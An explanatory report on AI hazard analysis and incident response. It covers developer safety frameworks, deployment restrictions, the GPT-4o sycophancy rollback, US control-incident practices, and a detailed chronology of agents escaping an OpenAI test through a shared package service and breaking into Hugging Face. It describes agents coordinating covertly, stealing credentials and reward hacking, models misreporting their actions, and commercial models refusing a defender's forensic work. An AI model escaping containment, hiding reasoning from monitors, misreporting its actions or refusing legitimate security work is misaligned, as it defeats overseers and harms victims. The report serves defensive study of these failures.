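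Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the cost of assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system, also rises with risk, though not in simple proportion. For the most critical aircraft software, assurance typically costs more than development. By contrast, they think that using red teams to check whether language models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may be suitable for a first look but falls far short of what so large a danger requires. So the returns to prior analysis may be diminishing, but from such a low level of effort that doing somewhat more could still be worthwhile.

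The list also has no natural end for a general-purpose model, because an analyst would have to consider everything people might ask of it and everywhere they might use it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest narrowing the system. A medical advice system never needs to query its language model about how to make a chemical weapon, and if the designers block such requests, nobody has to analyse them. Restricting the product may often take less work than extending the analysis, though a company that sells a general assistant would lose some of the product's generality.

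They also think analysts can anticipate many AI hazards by asking what a careless or malicious person would do in the same position. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from the people who talked to it, and within a day some of them had taught it to post racist messages. Anyone who had considered how strangers on the internet treat something new could have predicted something similar.

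### Do developers' frameworks claim too much?

Collman and colleagues published their critique in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, but the views in the series are not necessarily MIRI's. They reviewed versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks from between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that the companies identify risks one by one but never estimate the total. None of the five frameworks specified how much remaining risk the company would accept, or a process for producing probabilities.

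Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. In the same document, it committed to making a compelling case that none of the threat models it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. It is hard to see how anyone could make that case about a danger they say they don't understand. Collman and colleagues would accept an argument that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but they would also ask for an estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has thought of.

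A defender of the companies could reply that a framework is meant to set triggers for action, not to give a full account of the danger. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework but handles it through rules on how its models behave, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. The framework's April 2025 version, which replaced the one Collman and colleagues reviewed, also lists research categories for dangers that lack mature tests. This partly answers the complaint, because readers can now see some of what is missing.

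A precise figure may also give readers more confidence than an admission of ignorance would, even though nobody has a record from which to calculate the chance of an unimagined catastrophe. Collman and colleagues expect people to dispute the figures and see this as a large part of the reason to publish them. A wide range could meet both concerns. If a company's analysts put the chance of disaster somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, they would learn little about the model from that range, but it would be very useful in deciding whether to go ahead.

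Bloomfield and Rushby draw a different lesson from the fact that nobody can assure the inside of a trained model. They would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. For general-purpose AI, they would also rely heavily on resilience, by which they mean recovering from failures and adapting to them. For existential or irreversible harm, they would use resilience tools only to catch early warnings and near misses. The first item on their research agenda is better methods of hazard analysis.

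David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving the company, thinks the habit of fixing problems once they appear will fail with autonomous agents, according to The News International's summary of his October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with redundant systems that keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. This supports doing more work in advance, though much of that work would be adding layers of protection, and only part would be listing more hazards.

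### Reasons not to release, and not to train

A response team can stop a system that is already doing harm, but only prior analysis can give a developer a reason never to run the next one. Even if an incident makes people want to stop, the reason for holding back a model that has done nothing yet is still a prediction about what it would do.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model, because of internal test results. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

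Here the analysis worked, because testers found the faults before any customer encountered them. But the case was relatively easy, since the testers knew to look for deception and overreach and could compare the model with the previous one. We can infer little from it about hazards for which OpenAI has no test, and nobody can measure how much harm the decision prevented, because the model never reached the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the model, and it might find it harder to withhold one that customers would love.

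OpenAI had already trained the model by the time it decided, and it hopes to use the same base model for further training. An analysis this late can protect customers but not anyone the model might harm during training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) took up the idea and said that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

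*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For a training run, that context is the developer's own computers and whatever they connect to. OpenAI's guidelines accordingly cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how well the environment contains the model, and how well people can monitor it.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect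 at once. This is close to the lapsing approval in the STPA example.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so other stages need their own reviews. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next.

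The weak point is that the people who write the case, challenge it and hold the vetoes all work for a company that loses money when a run stops. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September after an agent exploited a gap in its network controls. OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as one reason for common standards. In News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company asks all leading developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems, with a first threshold based on whether they can reliably monitor the model. Under a shared rule, a company would lose less by acting on a worrying analysis. But somebody outside the companies would have to judge whether an analysis is worrying, and if every company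 used the same benchmarks, they might all miss the same hazard.

### Incidents as weakened claims

Ortega, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a law that would tie incident response to prior hazard analysis. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a national security case, which is a safety case about threats such as a large cyberattack. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

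For example, a developer might release a model partly on the claim that it can't help a technical user without security expertise exploit weaknesses in software. A month later, a student with no security training uses the model to break into a practice network she set up at home. She has harmed nobody, so there would be nothing to report under a definition that requires harm. Under Ortega's definition it is an incident, because it undermines the developer's argument for releasing the model. The agency learns of the problem before anyone is harmed, and the developer already knows which of its safeguards depended on the claim.

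The arrangement also means that gaps in the analysis cause gaps in the response. If nobody wrote a claim about some danger, an event that reveals it may not weaken any claim or set off an alarm, much as the storage agent's deletion alarm could have failed by counting only labelled backups. Broad claims at the top of the case give some protection, because a serious cyberattack would weaken the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, even if nobody had foreseen the method. Developers would still have an incentive to write claims so vague that few events could count against them, and the agency would need the power to reject such a case.

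Ortega limits the proposal to models that the public can use, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. The proposal would therefore not cover an escape during training or testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover some internal deployment, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. The phrase "any event" is also very broad, since users constantly find small ways around a popular model's safeguards. Unless the law specifies how much a claim must weaken before an event must be reported, the agency could receive so many reports that it misses the one it needs to act on within the day.

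## What does response capacity consist of, and how is it rehearsed?

Responders to an AI incident have to notice that something is wrong, decide how much to stop, stop it, and make the system fit to run again, often before they know the cause. A report to a government agency doesn't stop an agent that is already doing harm. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, warned against assuming that reporting mandates can substitute for the ability to respond. It also warned against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That is a fair objection to a 24-hour rule like Ortega's, though responders can seldom wait for a thorough analysis either.

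### Preparing to restrict a released model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to frontier AI. A deployment correction is a restriction a developer places on a model after release. The paper's plan has four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. The plan depends on customers reaching the model through a service the developer controls, so it can't help with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall its copies.

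Preparation starts with a threat model and attaches a threshold and an action to each danger in it. Suppose the danger is that an AI model makes biological weapons easier to design. The threshold might be evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for customers with safety-critical needs, and move everybody else back to the previous model. Including the harmless organism lets the developer act before anybody has designed a weapon.

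Responders also need a way to respond to dangers outside the threat model. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to train for behaviour nobody has identified yet, using general measures of severity, temporary restrictions during the investigation, and a known person to call. This is the preparation that can reduce harm outside the foreseeable share, f, in the formula from the second section.

Some customers need a substitute if they lose access to the model. An emergency service might switch to an older version, ordinary software or human operators, but only if it has kept one of them ready and its contract allows the developer to restrict access. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting the AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

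### From one user to everybody

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction. The last column of the table applies each to the storage agent from the first section.

| Restriction | Examples | For the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block an abusive account, or keep access only for an approved list | Suspend the agent for customers with unlabelled backups |
| On frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or calls to other software | Let the agent delete files for at most ten customers an hour |
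| On capabilities | Filter outputs, or limit what the model does without asking | Make the agent ask before each deletion |
| On uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or take away tools | Let the agent report on bills but not touch files |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, or destroy it | Revoke the agent's access everywhere |

The cap on frequency is perhaps the most underrated of these. If the developer had set it before release, the agent would have reached about 77 customers by 9:40 instead of 460, even if the support desk had still ignored the complaint and the engineer had still lacked authority. A cap gives slow responders more time, but it also slows legitimate work, so a developer has to decide how much speed its customers need.

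Narrow restrictions do less damage to innocent customers, but they fail if people can cause the same harm through the access that remains. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it had approved in advance. In another case, attackers with a leaked model learn to defeat a different company's filters. That company considers letting its approved customers keep access, but concludes that the attackers could break into their accounts, and withdraws the model from everybody.

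Rollback has a similar weakness, because an earlier version may have the same fault. If a developer can't tell whether earlier versions have it, O'Brien and colleagues would withdraw those versions too.

### Who notices, and who may stop the model

Developers can monitor a released model by testing it regularly, scanning its inputs and outputs, and collecting reports from users, outside researchers and the press. Staff then sort the alerts into real incidents, known activities such as an authorised security test, and false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving this work to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches an organisation's systems day and night, with a clear escalation route from the analyst on duty to the executive in charge of security.

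They leave it to each company to decide who may order a restriction, but describe several choices. Software should act alone where a person would be too slow. For example, a filter has to block instructions for making a pathogen before they reach the user, because afterwards the damage may be done. For slower failures, a company can give many people the power to stop. Toyota let any worker on a production line pull a cord to halt it, and Amazon has let customer support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. With similar power to stop the storage agent, the engineer who spotted its pattern at 8:30 would have saved 70 customers.

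Once someone decides to act, the developer alerts the authorities and any other developers whose models may share the fault, and works out how severe the incident is. It then applies the restriction and switches customers to their fallbacks. Security teams sometimes delay, because an attacker who doesn't know they have been noticed may reveal who they are and what they want. During recovery, the developer repairs the model, restores service, looks for the root cause and revises the threat model.

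### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI went through most of these steps in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI gave the timetable in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, staff had concluded that the model was not behaving as they intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they started a full rollback to the previous version, which took roughly 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable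 and avoid introducing new faults.

The first partial containment came more than three days after the release began, and the full rollback came about five days after. Recognising the problem took longer than fixing it. A faster rollback would have saved at most a day or two, while a test for sycophancy before release could have prevented the episode.

OpenAI did not require such a test for release. Its researchers had discussed sycophancy for some time, but their work was not part of the release process. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the experts' unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

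The users' approval was weak evidence because the trial measured much the same thing that had gone wrong in training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. The company believes that the new reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is the shared failure from the second section, in which a test and the thing it tests rest on the same mistake.

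Average user satisfaction would probably not have revealed the problem after release either, because people who enjoy flattery give it a thumbs-up. Over the weekend, people posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised plainly bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. Only users who are a little suspicious of the praise post such conversations and complain, and a developer that reads only the totals would miss those complaints.

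The rollback was fairly easy. OpenAI still had the previous version, and few people could have come to depend on an update that was four days old. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientists that invented facts, after three days. They worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. The rollback also couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

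OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence for them was testers' impressions.

### When the agent breaks its own limits

*Deployment corrections* is mainly about models that customers already use. By the summer of 2026, agents were escaping from developers' own tests, where there is no customer to block and often no user to complain. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is the signals intelligence agency, and CISA helps to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The document's full title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order told US agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov,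 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*), not because the systems have passed some new level of ability.

| Stage | Practices | Some of what they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Give agents only the access a task needs, assess the risk before a run, hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Watch agents' reasoning and network traffic, and keep agents away from the logs |
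| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Limit and shut down the activity | Save the model and its records, stop affected agents, pause similar ones |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Rebuild from trusted copies and test the controls |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Share timelines and transcripts with those affected |

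The stages resemble those of O'Brien and colleagues, which also came from NIST's guidance on computer security. The main difference is what the responder has to control. A developer restricts a released model mostly by changing what customers may do with it, but to contain an escaped agent, the developer has to revoke passwords the agent has collected, rebuild computers it has altered, and close any hidden route it has left for itself. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a related warning from a May 2026 NIST workshop that isolating one computer may not stop an agent, because it may have access to many tools and connected services.

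The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit gaps. Developers can catch an agent that has done so with a canary, a decoy placed where no legitimate task would lead, such as a fake password in a folder the agent has no reason to open. If anything tries the password, an agent has probably crossed a boundary, even if nobody knows how.

The central term in the practices is "control incident", an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether these limit the task or preserve human oversight. Policies can be implicit, so the storage agent's deletions would arguably count even if no written rule forbade them, since no operator wants customers' only backups destroyed. The GPT-4o update would not count, because the model did not exceed any limit on its task.

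In a control incident, the AI system itself causes the trouble, sometimes by attacking another computer, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is an attack by somebody on a computer system. The National Law Review notes that the agencies exclude actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, because they consider such an agent to be acting on instructions. The distinction helps responders find the right remedy, but they may not know at first whether an outsider directed the agent, and they need to stop it either way.

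The agencies also define a near miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. They ask developers to voluntarily report near misses to the government, and to explain the agent's unsanctioned actions, not just list the computers it compromised.

### Restarting without teaching the same lesson

Before restarting agents after an incident, a developer should rebuild the model and its surrounding software from copies it has verified, and patch or report the weaknesses the agents used. It should then check that the monitors, logs, network and permission limits, and shutdown mechanisms work. Finally, it should verify that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agents' actions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders should allow a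 run to resume only if they are satisfied with the level of risk.

The replay is a strong test of whether engineers have fixed the known route, but a weaker test of containment in general, because a more capable agent may soon find a new one.

A model may also learn from an incident that happens during training. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour that led to the incident nor makes later bad behaviour harder to detect. These two aims can conflict. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents attempt 1,000 tasks in one round of reinforcement learning. In 20 of them, the agents leave the test network, find the answer online and get full marks. The monitor catches 15 of the 20. If the developer only closes the gap in the network and continues with the model from the end of that round, that model has already been rewarded for escaping.

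Penalising the 15 attempts would leave the agents in the other five with full marks, so training would favour whatever they did differently. If they escaped without mentioning it in their written reasoning, the model would learn to leave escapes out of its reasoning, and the monitor would catch fewer of them next time.

A safer course would be to return to a version of the model saved before the round, close the gap, and keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. The developer would lose the training done since then, which may be expensive. The earlier version may also already have the tendency to look for a way out, which could have developed well before the first agent found one. The developer therefore has to keep versions of the model from several points in training, as well as the logs, to find out when the behaviour began.

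### What AI drills have rehearsed

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). More than 50 specialists spent four hours on a simulated cyber incident in a system that used AI. Cisco, which took part, names OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the other participants. SecurityWeek reports that the organisers wanted to find opportunities for sharing information, assess the participants' response procedures and identify improvements.

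CISA used the lessons to write an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA released the finished playbook in January 2025. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* calls it practical and actionable, but Cisco helped to develop it and no real emergency had yet tested it.

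The exercises produced guidance on how companies and agencies should work together, which matters when one company has the logs and another has the damaged computers. They did not test whether anybody could shut down a real model, and talking through a shutdown can't reveal a fault in the shutdown mechanism.

The exercises also rehearsed a different emergency from the ones that followed in 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on AI systems, as defined in CISA's playbook, and harm from the systems' misuse or malfunction. Its examples of malfunction include sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm, and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. An agent that breaks out to cheat on a test fits the second category, and a company could have followed the playbook closely without rehearsing such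 a case.

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Participants at a May 2026 workshop discussed exercises on failures by AI agents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) introduces the report on the workshop's findings, which NIST published in November. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists tabletop exercises among the ways a planned NIST community might find gaps. Government exercises on runaway agents were therefore still largely at the planning stage.

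Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that use AI, defines an incident response "posture" as a state in which the preparations are in place and the functions actually operate, so that people can assess an anomaly, respond to it and explain their reasons afterwards. An organisation chart does not meet this definition, and a company with a response team and a written plan can still fall short of it. A drill should establish whether the organisation has reached this state.

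The institute judges readiness by observability, how far people can see what an AI system is doing and why, and controllability, how far they can limit its effects. A company that can control a system but not observe it tends to stop too much, because it can't tell which part has failed. Without control, a company may see a failure but can't limit its effects. The storage agent's developer had control, because a manager could revoke access, but nobody there saw the pattern for over six hours.

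A live drill could test both. The developer might run a harmless program that behaves like an escaping agent on an isolated network, without warning the night staff, and measure how long they take to notice it, reach somebody with authority and cut it off. The US practices support parts of this by recommending drills, tests of control measures before use, and a check of shutdown mechanisms before a restart. They also warn against using AI systems to attack the controls if an agent that went too far could harm critical systems. The shutdown check should also take place before the first incident, because a developer that waits until recovery may find that the switch was broken when it was needed.

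### Failures that nobody notices

Response can't reduce the harm from a failure until someone notices the failure. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites an Anthropic disclosure that one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that this went undetected for 72 days. He sells security services, so he has an interest in stressing such gaps, but 72 days would still be a long response delay.

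He also objects that the practices are written for laboratories and leave out the organisations their agents break into, though the agencies ask developers to notify those organisations and share evidence with them. His criticism is stronger on detection, because an agent that uses a stolen login may look like an ordinary user in the victim's records, and the victim may have the only records that the agent couldn't alter. Victims therefore need their own response capacity, and many have little. The Japanese institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized firms had prepared emergency procedures for security incidents.

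### Alarms that are usually false

More sensitive monitors would catch more failures, but most of their alarms may be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents complete a million sessions a day, ten of them dangerous. A monitor that detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. At 15 minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 250 hours a day, or more than 30 people working eight-hour shifts. O'Brien and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, and an analyst who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row might well dismiss the next alarm even if it is real.

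If q is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile on average when

q × H > C

With q at 0.9%, a stop is justified only if the harm it would prevent is more than about 110 times the disruption it causes. Stopping a single session often meets this test, because the customer only has to start a task again, so software can reasonably do it after one doubtful alarm. Shutting the model down for everybody rarely meets it, so a wider stop needs either better evidence or a much larger danger. A canary helps because almost nothing harmless sets it off, which makes q much higher.

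Waiting for a person to confirm the alarm may also take too long. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may happen faster than human responders can react. The US practices therefore recommend that software shut down the affected agents and that developers pause similar ones. They also call for shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or are tampered with, since those monitors may not raise an alarm.

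### Stopping something valuable

Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as more people use it. A shutdown can break customers' products, drive them to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes that the teams that respond well "did the governance work when it was boring." He advises companies to work out in advance what they can isolate without breaking their operations, and the consequences of doing nothing.

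Even where H clearly outweighs C, the engineer who has to decide may weigh them differently. The lost revenue is certain and everybody will know who caused it, while the harm is only likely and may fall on strangers. If the alarm was false, she has stopped valuable work for nothing, and if it was real and the stop succeeded, nobody will see the harm she prevented. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think developers may need outside support for shutdown decisions, such as regulation, industry standards or financial incentives.

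Companies can also set the thresholds for a stop in advance, so that stopping becomes a routine duty rather than a personal judgement. Management can promise not to punish mistaken stops made in good faith, although staff may not believe this until someone has made one and kept their job.

Response capacity also depends on how hard it is to restart agents after a stop. The US practices rightly require extensive checks before agents resume after a control incident. But if every stop led to the same checks, an engineer might hesitate to act on a doubtful alarm, knowing that she could halt a training run for days. A developer could avoid this by letting anyone on duty order a hold of, say, 30 minutes, during which the agents stop but keep their work. If the alarm proves false, the agents carry on, and the full checks apply only if the alarm is real.

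## What did the 2026 break-ins by AI agents show about each?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a detailed chronology in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), so outsiders can see much of what its staff knew and decided at each point.

### From the first notes to the break-in

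The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where they could run code. OpenAI meant to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another, but it let them download software from Artifactory, a package service inside its research network. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service, partly by using what they had read in the notes.

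Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software weaknesses. They recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way through the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

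Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it went down. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

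Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents reached the internet through another weakness in Artifactory. They had a new message board by that afternoon. On 9 July they took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and on 10 July one of them posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which it had found exposed online. At 4:38 on 11 July they extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's own systems. They then ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

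Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 on 19 July a monitor alerted OpenAI to strange activity in its research network, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the evaluation. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack.

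OpenAI began stopping the agents about eight and a half days after they first stole secrets from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which had no control over the agents, shut them out after roughly two and a half days, according to its technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's alert came from the agents' attack on its own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only from Hugging Face.

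### An outdated view of the threat

The break-ins can be read as a failure of prior hazard analysis. OpenAI wrote that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, but they left many agents sharing one service and one set of credentials. That setup is reasonable if the danger is a single agent making a forbidden connection, but much weaker against many agents that can find unknown flaws in the service and tell one another about them.

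METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. An analyst who pictured one agent in one sandbox would have had no reason to expect collaboration like this.

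OpenAI could have foreseen some of the causes. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its 898 tasks might be impossible, and before the incident none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved, an internal research model, to be highly persistent. Anyone who considered how such a model would handle an impossible task might well have guessed that it would look for a way to cheat. OpenAI later reviewed a training run behind the model and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings, and that training had sometimes rewarded this.

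A prior hazard analysis would probably have missed other causes. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They continued because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained those answers, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring.

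OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers would have helped little if METR is right. Cutting the sandboxes off from any service with an internet connection would have worked in either case. A general worry about what capable agents might do with a network would have been enough reason to do this, much as with requiring approval for every deletion in the storage example.

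Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that even a company's leaders can lose track of any one ability of its models because the models are now capable in so many ways (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### Warnings that people saw

The other reading is that the response failed, since OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The decision of 27 June is perhaps the most revealing, and it can be judged by the last section's rule for when to stop. The responders knew that the alarm was real, and stopping an internal evaluation would have cut off no customers. If they weighed the decision by that rule, they must have thought the agents were unlikely to do much harm.

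The technical report gives no reason for their advice, but a plausible one is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so staff would expect to see some hacking. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts were harmless, and without that number it would be unfair to judge the decision only by what happened two weeks later. If the staff did misjudge the harm, the mistake was in their threat model as much as in their response.

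Stopping that run would have helped only if somebody had also held back the other runs until OpenAI understood the behaviour, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluations that started after the restart. The restart on 7 July therefore seems the more damaging mistake. By then responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and they had spent about two days closing the holes they knew of. The agents found another within about a day.

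Rebuilding the server also did not change the model. The agents that built the second message board were running a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI had repaired its network, but the model kept the behavior it had learned in training. The October 2026 US practices on "training-safe recovery" address this danger.

The events of 19 July make a simpler case for faster response. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the secrets included credentials for the company's security monitor. Responders could have prevented this by stopping the run within two and a half hours, before the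 agents read the secrets, and they would not have needed a theory of the agents' motives to do so.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and so did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't say that staffing played a part, but a developer that plans its incident response around office hours should take this timing into account.

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack and that AI agents had helped it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the first commercial models it tried refused much of the work, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. Forlini identifies them as Anthropic's models. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have one ready.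 Nobody seems to have planned for the way safeguards against misuse slowed a victim's response.

The attack may also have weakened partly by chance. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time, around the start of 12 July, but could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, a week before OpenAI knew about the attack.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

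OpenAI uses AI monitors to read its agents' written reasoning and actions. It claims its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The timing is plausible because the agents reached the internet more than three days before they extracted Hugging Face's first secrets, and they discussed their plans openly on the board. "More than a day" might still have been too late for the application on Modal, which the agents had taken over about 44 hours before they got into Hugging Face.

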